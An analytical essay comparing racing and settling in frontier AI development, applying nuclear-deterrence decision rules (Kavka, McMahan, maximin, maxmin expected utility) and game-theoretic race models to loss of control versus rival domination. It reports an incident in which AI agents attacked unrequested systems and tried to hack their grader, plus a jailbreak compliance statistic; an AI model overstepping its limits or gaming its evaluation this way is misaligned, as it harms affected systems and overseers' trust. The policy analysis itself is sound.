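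A defender of deterrence could dispute most of this, and McMahan says only that neither assumption is obviously true. But even this doubt is a serious problem for a rule that works only when the chooser is confident of the order.

Kavka was unsure how to rank the options in a closely related comparison. In his book, he considers milder forms of deterrence, such as threatening only military and economic targets far from cities, and writes that nobody really knows whether they would deter less well. He would still keep the harsher threat unless a milder one had clear moral advantages, because a single failure could be catastrophic. He could reply that a mild threat differs much more from no nuclear threat than from a harsher one, which makes the first pair easier to rank. That is plausible, but the ranking then depends on a judgment about Soviet leaders.

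Which policy is more dangerous may also depend on how far ahead people look. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* points out that even a very low yearly risk of nuclear war makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough years, unless the risk declines. If deterrence carries a 1% chance of war every year, and disarmament a single 40% chance of domination soon after the weapons are gone, deterrence is less dangerous for about fifty years and more dangerous after that. Lackey noted that a nuclear winter might kill 200 million people outside the United States, as many as American drivers would kill in 10,000 years at 20,000 deaths a year. He asked whether anyone could honestly believe that deterrence would last that long without a catastrophe.

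Lackey, who opposed deterrence, disliked appeals to ignorance even when other opponents made them. One of those opponents, the philosopher Anthony Kenny, had to answer the objection that a Soviet attack was unlikely with deterrence and almost certain without it. In *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, a review of Kenny's book, Lackey (1986) says it is better to argue at length that such estimates are false than to say that nobody knows the probabilities. If he is right, people who appeal to two-dimensional uncertainty may be giving up too early on arguing about the probabilities.

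McMahan proposes a different rule, which gives more weight to the graver disaster. Under this rule, one policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely, provided that the increase isn't significantly greater than the decrease and other bad effects don't outweigh the benefit. The rule takes more account of the stakes than Kavka's does, but it requires more knowledge. A government would have to compare the sizes of two changes in probability, and Kavka doubted that it had reliable figures for any of these probabilities. McMahan allows that if disarmament made domination almost certain, it might be rational to keep the weapons even when his rule favoured giving them up.

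### The appeal of certainty

In *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty*, Goodin (1995) complains that deterrence theorists had become too comfortable with uncertainty, teaching that no deterrent is perfect and that people must learn to live with the risk of war. He warns against giving up on certainty where people can reasonably seek it and, as the title indicates, looks for it in disarmament.

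A superpower with no nuclear weapons can't fight a two-sided nuclear war, but it can still suffer a nuclear attack. McMahan concedes that a rival might use a few nuclear weapons to force a surrender, and counts that destruction as part of the harm of domination. Disarmament would therefore eliminate the risk of two-sided nuclear war but increase the risk of domination. Under Kavka's rule, eliminating a risk entirely has no extra value, so cutting the total chance of disaster from 5% to zero counts exactly as much as cutting it from 10% to 5%.

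### The rule applied to racing and settling

In the running example, each option can lead to only one disaster, so Kavka's rule compares m, the probability of loss of control, with b, the probability of betrayal. At m = 0.20 and b = 0.15, it favors settling, whereas expected utility favors racing, by 80 to 76.5.

The rules conflict because Kavka's leaves out the larger prize for a successful race. With both disasters worth 0, they give different answers whenever m lies between b and 0.10 + 0.9b. For b = 0.15, that means between 0.15 and 0.235, where racing is more dangerous but the larger prize makes up for the added risk. Following Kavka's rule in this band lowers expected utility by at most 10 points, which some governments would accept for a lower chance of ruin. The loss is much larger for a government that cares mostly about supremacy. If it values a successful settlement at only 40,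 the rule still favors settling, even though racing has an expected utility of 80 and settling 34.

At these probabilities the choice doesn't have the structure that Kavka described. Racing's only advantage is its larger prize, since it carries the greater risk of disaster and, if extinction is worse than subjection, the worse disaster too.

His dilemma appears when loss of control is the less likely disaster. At m = 0.10 and b = 0.15, the rule favors racing, which also has the higher expected utility, 90 to 76.5, if both disasters are worth 0. If betrayal is still worth 0 but loss of control is worth less than −135, settling has the higher expected utility, but Kavka's rule still favors racing. This is Lackey's objection again, and it should worry anyone who counts the loss of all future generations as part of the harm.

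When the probabilities are vaguer, the rule can no longer settle the choice. If m could lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.40 and b anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50, racing might be safer by 45 percentage points or more dangerous by 30. Two quantities can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap, just as someone can know that one brother is taller than the other without knowing either one's height. But there is no obvious way to make such a direct comparison here, because the difficulty of controlling an advanced AI system is mostly a technical question, while whether a rival will cheat is mostly a political one.

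The dangers may also move in opposite directions. A rival that believes advanced AI is very hard to control has less reason to cheat by building it in secret. If that belief is correct, m is high and b may be low, which favours settling. If control is easy and the rival knows it, m is low and cheating is tempting, which favours racing. A government that can't tell which situation it is in can't rank the two probabilities.

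### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The two disasters would fall on different people. McMahan argues that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for Americans, for people in neutral countries and for future generations. He suggests that Soviet rule over the world might leave many people no worse off than they already were. Lackey calculated that the countries practising deterrence had 33% of the world's population, so two thirds of humanity bore a risk that their governments had not chosen. He cites the legal scholar George Fletcher's view that it is unfair to impose a risk on people who can't impose a similar one in return.

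This part of the comparison carries over to AI fairly well. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people, but a system that nobody controls would threaten everyone. Someone in a third country might care a great deal about loss of control and little about which power won. A utilitarian therefore has more reason than either government to call loss of control the worse disaster.

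The case for treating domination as much less bad than nuclear war is weaker when the dominant power has advanced AI. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, still calls nuclear use the greater evil, and McMahan could add that the Soviets would find it almost impossible to subdue the United States. But a regime that could automate its police and army would not need much cooperation from the people it ruled. Its victory might last indefinitely, which would make it more reasonable to score betrayal as low as loss of control, as the running example does. However, the prospects after loss of control are also bleaker than those after nuclear war. When McMahan wrote in 1983, most scientists seemed to agree that a nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction, although he later added that research on nuclear winter had raised the odds.

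A settlement also differs from unilateral disarmament. The United States could have scrapped its weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything, whereas a settlement requires the rival to stop too and may include inspections. Other things being equal, a rival should be less likely to betray a settlement than to dominate a country that disarmed unilaterally, so an argument against unilateral disarmament doesn't automatically count against settling.

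On the other hand, settling can't provide the certainty that Goodin wanted from disarmament. A two-sided nuclear war requires two armed states, but a single developer can lose control of its AI. If the rival breaks the settlement and then loses control, the state that kept its word suffers the disaster it settled to avoid. This makes betrayal worse, but it doesn't raise the probability of disaster under the settlement, because the rival has already cheated. Racing can also lead to both disasters, since the racer may come second. A government should add any chance of that to m before applying Kavka's rule, and it counts in favour of settling.

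Kavka and McMahan disagreed less than their conclusions suggest, because they were judging different policies. In his book, Kavka sets aside the superpowers' actual policies as far inferior to minimum deterrence, and asks whether minimum deterrence is better than disarming. McMahan was attacking actual policy, but he says that keeping only the smallest arsenal able to deter a nuclear attack has much to recommend it, at least for a time, and that the Soviet reaction would show whether it was safe to go further. A government might similarly slow its AI development partway and watch what its rival does, or try to deter the rival from racing. Kavka's rule can compare any number of options, but the government must rank the probability of disaster for each one it adds.

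## The 2026 plans to slow frontier AI: does each option carry both catastrophes?

By the end of 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for a partial slowdown of this sort. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for a law that would slow, but not stop, work on the most capable models, known as frontier models. Amodei fears both losing control of AI and an authoritarian state building it first. A slowdown might reduce the first risk but increase the second.

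### What each side is afraid of

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argues at length for staying ahead. Anthropic fears that authoritarian rulers could use powerful AI to automate surveillance and repression. The paper contrasts two versions of 2028. In one, democracies lead China by perhaps 12 to 24 months and set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese companies have caught up or pulled ahead, and authoritarian governments shape the rules. To secure that lead, Anthropic wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and a crackdown on Chinese companies that copy American models by training on their outputs.

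Katzke and Futerman recount in *The Manhattan Trap* that in 2024 a commission reporting to Congress on China recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Because every company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. They did not ask for the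 slowdown to begin immediately.

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from the racers' own premises. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other military. A system that powerful would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it got out of control. And for one country to gain such an advantage, AI would probably have to improve very suddenly, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a Manhattan Project. It has less force against Anthropic, which expects a long contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. Anthropic also concedes that a close race would push companies to skip safety checks, and hopes a bigger lead would relieve that pressure. A bigger lead would help only if the leader were willing to give up some of it to be careful.

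### Amodei's plan and its critics

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

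He proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, and that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on safety research.

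In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned this into principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait. It also delayed the main stage of training for its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

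Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan regulatory capture because big companies can afford to comply and start-ups can't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after the September essay, Karpf (2026) had already questioned whether the AI industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. Both objections are about who would gain from the plan, and they could be right even if a slowdown made everyone safer.

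Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that the slowdown is far too small. He compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but only slows from 90 km/h to 85. As an optimistic case, he supposes that after AI can fully improve itself, it will take six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra time Amodei wanted.

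The longer wait should worry anyone who cares mainly about America's lead over China, which Anthropic put at several months or more in May. The evaluation group METR has found that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A company that lost all that help during each wait would work at about half speed, so it would lose 6 to 9 months of progress over 12 to 18 months of waiting. In practice it would lose less, because it could keep using its older models. But if only American companies waited, they could still lose a large part of their lead. Amodei hopes to protect the lead by keeping the export controls on chips while the United States seeks an agreement with China.

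The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but Congress had passed nothing by early December. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no real enforcement of any limits.

### Both disasters under both options

So far the running example has given racing and settling one disaster each. The physicist Arthur Compton reasoned similarly about the chance that the first atomic test would destroy the earth's atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that chance. But this makes sense only if giving up the bomb would have kept the atmosphere safe. If the Nazis had then tested a bomb themselves, the world would have run the same risk, and any survivors would have been enslaved.

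Settling has the same weakness, since a rival that cheats may lose control of its own AI. Katzke and Futerman include this risk in an example where an imaginary United States has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence, which leads either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. They assume that a state concerned only with its own survival would count these outcomes as equally bad, so it would build the system because 10% is less than 20%. They are predicting how self-interested states would act, not recommending it.

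The example leaves out the possibility that the United States races and comes second. Suppose instead that a state has a 75% chance of winning the race, and that whoever wins has a 20% chance of losing control. Suppose also that a rival has a 15% chance of breaking a settlement, and loses control in a third of those cases. These figures are invented, but they show how both disasters can occur under either option.

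| | Race | Settle |
|---|---|---|
| The state wins safely, or the settlement holds | 60% | 85% |
| The rival dominates | 20% | 10% |
| Someone loses control | 20% | 5% |

Both options now have the same worst outcome, whichever disaster the government thinks is worse, so maximin again ranks them equally. When only racing could end in extinction, a government that thought extinction worse than subjection had a reason to settle under maximin. It loses that reason once a betrayed settlement can end in extinction too.

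Rules that use probabilities can still rank the options. With both disasters still worth 0, racing has an expected utility of 60 and settling has 76.5. Racing scored 80 before the example allowed for losing the race. Kavka's rule also favors settling, because the total probability of disaster is 15% with settling and 40% with racing.

A rival that cheated might lose control of its AI, although a secret project would have fewer chips and fewer people, so it might never get that far. But nobody outside could check the project's safety. Anthropic reports that as of last year only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations, and that one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are mostly about misuse, but anyone who cites them as a reason to stay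 ahead of China can't easily dismiss the risk of an accident there.

Katzke and Futerman name two more dangers of racing. A state about to gain a decisive advantage threatens its rivals' nuclear deterrents, so they might attack its data centres before it finishes. Even if the state wins and keeps control of the system, the few people in charge of it could use it to seize power at home, so winning may be worth much less than 100 to everyone else. A settlement could also lead to war if one side discovered that the other had a secret project near completion.

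### Does a bigger catastrophe stop the race?

It seems natural to expect states to be more careful when they have more to lose. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this can fail when both states would suffer the same catastrophe. In his model two states are racing to deploy AGI. The leader, who deploys first, pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise both states lose D. Their expected payoffs are

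Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to go first if the leader's payoff is higher. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels. As long as S is less than a half, the state goes first when

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

and D has dropped out of the decision. Suppose that the follower gets nothing, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, the prize is 20, the cost is 10 and a catastrophe costs each state 100. Leading is then worth −14 and following is worth −20, so the state deploys even though it expects to lose by it. If a catastrophe costs 1,000 instead, the payoffs fall to −194 and −200, and leading is still better by 6.

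With a catastrophe of size D = 100, a state goes first for any prize above 12.5, although deploying has a positive expected payoff only above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". A planner who added up both states' losses would require a prize above 62.5. Raising D to 1,000 moves the 37.5 threshold to 262.5 and leaves the 12.5 threshold unchanged, which makes the region ten times as wide.

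A state that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it gives itself an 80% chance of building safe AGI and its rival 70%, going first appears to cut the risk of a catastrophe by ten percentage points. With D at 100, this is worth 10, enough to offset the whole downside of deploying, so the state would go first for any prize, however small. A larger D now speeds up the race. Tan calls this the saviour premium and gives Amodei as one example. In his November essay, Amodei denies wanting to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, though he also insists that authoritarian states must not get there first.

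The cancellation depends on Tan's definition of following, in which a state doesn't deploy while its rival deploys at the same level of risk. The model has no payoff for a world where both hold back. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war does discourage a first strike.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in a model that Tan summarises. In it, two states choose whether to develop AGI safely before a race is under way. When the harm from misaligned AGI is smaller than the advantage of moving first, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. When the harm is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable, meaning neither state would gain by abandoning it alone.

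Roussel and colleagues work out how large the catastrophe has to be. Each state either pauses or races. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and an uncontrolled superintelligence costs both states C. A racing state that wins loses control 15% of the time, while a pausing state that wins never does. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, though less so when people are more uncertain about how to build superintelligence. They measure this uncertainty by σ. For evenly matched states, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses if

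C ≥ ½ × (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) − 1

and the best reply to a rival that races if

C ≥ ½ × (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) − 1

where B is 0.15/σ, and ½ is each state's chance of losing when both do the same thing. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The paper gives names to the resulting "strategic worlds":

- **Preemption:** below 1.6, both states race.
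- **Trust:** between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to, and otherwise races.
- **Safe Harmony:** above 8.9, both states pause whatever they expect.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. This requires one state to be well ahead. If the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning when both do the same thing, it happens for C between about 1.0 and 3.7.

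Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for evenly matched states to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting is less tempting when it may not succeed. Keeping σ at 0.1 but cutting the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9.

A government that considers domination as bad as loss of control has W = 1 and C = 0, so in this model it races against an equal rival. This does not by itself rule out the settlement in the running example, because the model assumes that one state still wins after a mutual pause, which makes the pause worth only 0.5 to each. If the states agreed to share the benefits and each got 0.9, cheating while the other paused would be worth less, about 0.69. Each state would then keep the agreement if it trusted the other to, even with C = 0. Sharing has a similar effect in Tan's model, where the example's states would hold out for the planner's 62.5 if the follower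 were guaranteed 40% of the prize.

The models differ mainly on whether one state's restraint can make a catastrophe less likely. In Tan's model it can't, because the rival deploys anyway and is just as likely to fail. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses may still win, and if it wins, nobody loses control. Abraham, Kavner and Moon allow both states to hold back from the start.

Restraint probably does more good early on. Anthropic says that Chinese companies stay close partly by copying American models, and Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If so, a leader that slows down also slows the companies behind it. This no longer holds once a rival can finish developing advanced AI without help, and Tan's model then fits better.

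In all of these models, the states use probabilities to compare expected payoffs, rather than a worst-case rule. Each model's solution is an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither state would want to change alone. Maximin gives strange results with the same payoffs. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state can end up with −C if it races, or if it pauses while its rival races. Maximin therefore ranks racing and pausing equally for every value of C, and the thresholds disappear. In Tan's model, the worst result is −D − I for deploying and −D for waiting, so maximin favors waiting only because it saves the cost of deployment.

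*The Manhattan Trap* has a simpler table, in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, the discussion implies that it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Under maximin, each state should race, because the worst payoff from racing is 1 and the worst from restraint is 0. But that 1 is an average of the good and terrible outcomes of a race that may kill everyone, and a worst-case rule can't be applied sensibly unless the table lists those outcomes separately.

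### Slowing down in stages

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and have safeguards in place before each step up. Altman and Brockman warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

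A limit of this kind could improve the worst case if it ruled out any system that could escape, and if everyone obeyed it. A state that obeyed alone would be safe from its own AI but not from its rival's. Whether the limit would help therefore depends on how well anyone could check that others were obeying it.

Suppose inspectors catch nine in ten breaches early enough to restore the settlement. In the running example, the chance of a successful betrayal falls from 15% to 1.5%, and the expected utility of settling rises from 76.5 to about 88.7. But the worst outcome still has a utility of 0, so settling ranks no higher under maximin unless the inspectors catch every breach.

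Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and to have little connection with the rest of the economy, the conditions under which arms inspections have worked in the past. This is harder to believe in 2026, because companies are automating AI research with models much like the ones they sell. An inspector would have to judge how a company was using a model as well as whether it had one. Evaluators inside the companies could help with that, but China would have to admit them too.

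Monitoring could be dangerous even if it gave each state perfect information about its rival's progress. Tan argues that it would calm a race while both states were far from AGI, since each could see that it had time. Near the end, however, a state that saw its rival about to finish might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. The worst case of a monitored slowdown is therefore a final rush to deploy, when the systems are most powerful.

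### Restraint with insurance

A state could also settle but keep spare computing capacity and a trained team ready to restart if the rival cheated. Amodei wants to keep the export controls while negotiating with China, which would offer similar protection because a rival with fewer chips would take longer to turn a breach into a victory.

If a race restarted from behind is worth 40, the insurance raises the expected utility of settling with a 15% chance of betrayal from 76.5 to 82.5. But a restarted race can still end in defeat or loss of control, so the worst case stays the same. The insurance also has its own worst case. Spare capacity kept ready for a restart looks exactly like spare capacity kept ready for a breach, and if both states keep some, either can break out quickly. Export controls insure only the United States, so China would have to accept a settlement that left it more exposed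 to cheating than the United States was.

As another kind of insurance, Tan suggests that anyone deploying AGI first deposit a large sum with an independent custodian, and lose it if they deploy without a safety certificate. In his example, a deposit of 50 raises the prize at which a state would go first from 12.5 to 25. To make states as cautious as the planner, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which he admits nobody could pay if the catastrophe were global ruin. He also concedes that a state might think its deposit worth losing in exchange for total dominance.

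His other proposal is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize, but a winner with complete military superiority could refuse to hand it over. Even if the share were certain, it would only make domination less terrible. A rival that cheated might still lose control of its AI, and the share would then be worthless. To improve the worst outcome of a settlement, a government has to address both domination and loss of control.

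### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a scheme that doesn't require an agreement. They expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Each state would hold back because it knew its project would probably not survive. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

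In Tan's terms, sabotage is a penalty that falls only on the state trying to go first, so it doesn't cancel out, and a heavy enough penalty could keep both states out of the suicide region. Sabotage also comes before deployment, so his point that nobody could retaliate against a state that already had AGI doesn't apply.

Like inspection, though, the threat of sabotage works only against projects that the rival can see. A state that hid its project well enough could still win the race or lose control of its AI, so the worst case is no better than before. If sabotage stopped every project in time, it would prevent both disasters, but the states would then risk war. Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might gamble that a limited strike would lead only to a limited war. A state might also strike a data centre that was doing nothing forbidden. Whether sabotage would improve on the present situation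 depends on how likely nuclear war would be, and the people who argued about deterrence in the 1980s couldn't agree on that even after decades of experience.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools, and better ways of seeing what a rival is doing would help all of these schemes. Inspectors need them, states need them to know when to restart or sabotage a project, and Tan's deposits would need someone to certify that a system was safe. But there is evidence against relying on monitoring alone. Roussel and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely, because the competitors skimp on safety. Tan proposes combining monitoring with a guaranteed share for the loser. If he is right, the states should agree on the shares before either is close enough to sprint,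 while neither has the power to ignore the agreement.

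## One race-or-settle decision under different sets of probabilities

Even with inspectors, insurance and threats of sabotage, a government would have to choose between racing and settling without probabilities it could trust. Maxmin expected utility scores each option by its expected utility under the prior that is worst for that option, so the choice depends on which priors the government includes. The running example shows how much the choice depends on them.

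In the simple version, each option can fail in only one way. Success is worth 100 for racing and 90 for settling, and both disasters are worth 0. With a 20% chance of loss of control (m) and a 15% chance of betrayal (b), racing has the higher expected value, 80 to 76.5.

### Ruling nothing out

A government that claims no knowledge at all includes every possible prior in the set. Racing and settling then tie at 0, as they do under maximin.

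Suppose the government considers betrayal slightly less terrible than loss of control and gives it a value of 10. Settling then scores 10, which is higher than racing. If the government instead considers betrayal the worse disaster and gives it −10, racing scores higher. A change of only 0.01 in either direction would produce the same rankings.

Nobody has learned anything about AI or the rival in the meantime. The decision depends entirely on whether domination by a rival is worse than losing control of AI, so forecasting cannot change it. A government that knows nothing about the probabilities therefore has to be very sure which outcome it considers worse, which is hard when nobody has lived through either.

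Maxmin expected utility may still give a tie when the advisers know something about the probabilities. Suppose they are certain that loss of control is no more likely than betrayal, but can't put a figure on either. Racing then has the higher expected utility under every prior in the set except the one that makes both disasters certain, where both options are worth 0. That single prior is enough to produce the tie. Kavka's disaster avoidance principle would favor racing unless the two disasters were exactly equally likely.

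### Ranges

Most governments would rule out the extremes. Suppose the advisers think m could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.40 and b anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50. Kavka's rule gave no answer with these ranges, but maxmin expected utility does. Racing does worst when m is at the top of its range, and settling does worst when b is at the top of its range:

Racing: 100 × (1 − 0.40) = 60

Settling: 90 × (1 − 0.50) = 45

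Racing has the higher worst-case score, at 60. If better intelligence about the rival cuts the top of b's range to 0.30, settling scores 90 × 0.70 = 63 and becomes the better choice. The two options tie when 90 × (1 − b) = 60, or b = 1/3. An adviser who raises the highest reasonable chance of betrayal from 32% to 35% therefore changes the recommendation from settling to racing. Anyone who wants to steer the decision has an obvious way to do so by shifting the top of a range.

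The bottom of each option's range never affects its score. Suppose new research raises the advisers' lowest estimate of the chance of loss of control from 5% to 35%. Racing now looks much worse, but it still scores 60 because the top of the range hasn't moved. Similarly, if the advisers discover that the chance of betrayal might be as low as one in a thousand, but still can't exclude 50%, settling still scores 45.

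With these ranges, the government makes the same choice as a Bayesian who sets m at 0.40 and b at 0.50. The two would disagree about other options, such as a bet that pays 100 if racing would lead to loss of control. The Bayesian would value that bet at 40, but the government would value it at only 5, because the worst prior for the bet is the one with the lowest m. Someone who follows maxmin expected utility evaluates each option using the worst prior for that option, and has no fixed view that AI is dangerous.

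The unanimity rule does use the lower ends of the probability ranges. Racing's expected utility runs from 60 to 95 and settling's from 45 to 81, so some priors favor racing, others favor settling, and the rule ranks neither above the other. Racing would win under every combination of m and b only if the lowest reasonable chance of betrayal were above one third.

### A best guess and a share of doubt

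A government might prefer to start from its best guess and admit that the guess could be worthless. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination*, describe someone who is, say, 90% certain of one prior but fears, with a 10% chance, that this conviction is completely wrong and leaves them perfectly ignorant. The matching set of priors is a contamination set. If p is the baseline prior and e is the share of doubt, the set contains every prior of the form

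(1 − e) × p + e × q

where q can be any prior whatever. The expected utility of an option f under such a mixture is (1 − e) × EUₚ(f) + e × EU_q(f). The first term is the same for every member of the set. The second is smallest when q puts all its probability on the state where f does worst, and it then equals e times the floor. The score is therefore

V(f) = (1 − e) × EUₚ(f) + e × floor of f

When the doubt e is 0.1, racing scores 0.9 × 80 = 72 and settling scores 0.9 × 76.5 = 68.85. At e = 0.5 the scores are 40 and 38.25, and at e = 0.99 they are 0.80 and 0.765. Since both floors are 0, doubt reduces both scores by the same proportion, so racing scores higher whenever e is below 1, and the options tie at e = 1.

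So a government that is 99% sure its estimates are worthless would still follow them. This makes some sense, because if the estimates are worthless, the rule assumes catastrophe either way, and only the remaining 1% can distinguish the options. But it is strange advice for someone who adopted a worst-case rule because they distrusted the estimates, and who would have settled if the baseline for m had been 0.24 instead of 0.20.

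Doubt does matter when another option has a better worst case. If another option guaranteed the government 50, it would stop racing once e passed 0.375, because racing's score would then be below 50.

It also matters if betrayal is less bad than loss of control. When betrayal is worth 10, settling has a baseline expected utility of 0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 10 = 78. Racing scores 80 × (1 − e), and settling scores 78 × (1 − e) + 10e. Settling wins when

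78 − 68e > 80 − 80e

which is when e is greater than one sixth. More generally, the share of doubt has to exceed d / (d + g), where d is racing's lead at the baseline prior and g is how much higher settling's floor is.

| Value of betrayal | Settling at the baseline prior | Settling wins when doubt exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 75 | never |
| 0 | 76.5 | never |
| 1 | 76.65 | 77% |
| 5 | 77.25 | 35% |
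| 10 | 78 | 17% |
| 20 | 79.5 | 2.4% |

This is less abrupt than total ignorance, where a value of 0.01 for betrayal was enough to determine the choice. Here a small difference between the disasters affects the choice only if the government has very little confidence in its baseline.

### More doubt about one danger

Nishimura and Ozaki's rule applies the same share of doubt to every option. A government might trust one of its estimates more than the other. Suppose it applies a share of 0.10 to racing and 0.05 to settling:

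Racing: 0.90 × 80 = 72

Settling: 0.95 × 76.5 ≈ 72.7

Settling scores higher, even though racing has the higher expected utility at the baseline and both floors are 0. If the shares are swapped, racing scores 76 and settling about 68.9. In both cases, the scores are still the lowest expected utilities over an ordinary set of priors. The ranges in that set reach 0.28 for m and about 0.19 for b in the first case, and 0.24 for m and 0.235 for b in the second.

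There are reasonable arguments for either assignment. Nobody has built a superintelligent system, whereas governments have decades of experience with arms agreements and how states cheat on them, so perhaps the estimate for racing deserves more doubt. But a government can test the systems its own companies build and can't directly observe what a rival's leaders intend, so perhaps the estimate for settling deserves more. With settling's share at 0.05, the choice changes once racing's share exceeds about 0.092. Racing shares of 0.08 and 0.10 therefore lead to different choices, and an adviser would need to be very confident to claim that the second was right and the first wrong.

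### Distance from a baseline

The government can also admit every prior within a chosen distance of the baseline. It has to pick a measure of distance and a radius, which is the greatest distance it will allow. At a radius of 0, the set contains only the baseline, and the rule is to maximize expected utility. As the radius grows, the set includes more extreme priors, and every score falls or stays the same.

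The simplest measure of distance between two priors is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. A radius of r lets m rise to 0.20 + r and b to 0.15 + r. Racing then scores 80 − 100r, while settling scores 76.5 − 90r because it has a smaller prize to lose. The scores are equal at r = 0.35, and beyond that settling scores higher until both reach 0. So greater caution eventually favors settling, even though the floors are equal and a contamination set around the same baseline never favored it.

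Economists often use relative entropy instead. For two priors q and p it is

R(q‖p) = Σ q(s) × ln( q(s) / p(s) )

where the sum runs over the states s. It is zero when the priors agree, and infinite if q gives some probability to a state that p rules out. The following scores use all priors whose relative entropy from the baseline is no more than the radius.

| Radius | Highest m | Highest b | Racing | Settling |
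|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 80 | 76.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.335 | 0.273 | 66.5 | 65.4 |
| 0.107 | 0.402 | 0.336 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.483 | 0.412 | 51.7 | 52.9 |

Relative entropy measures how quickly evidence would expose a mistaken belief, which helps in judging whether a radius of 0.107 is large or small. If q were true and someone believed p, each independent observation would add R(q‖p) on average to the logarithm of the odds in favor of q. At 0.107, about 28 observations would shift the odds by a factor of twenty. In a field with plenty of data, a sensible radius would include the priors that the data haven't yet ruled out. A government has no such guide, because it can't repeatedly launch superintelligent systems and count how many escape.

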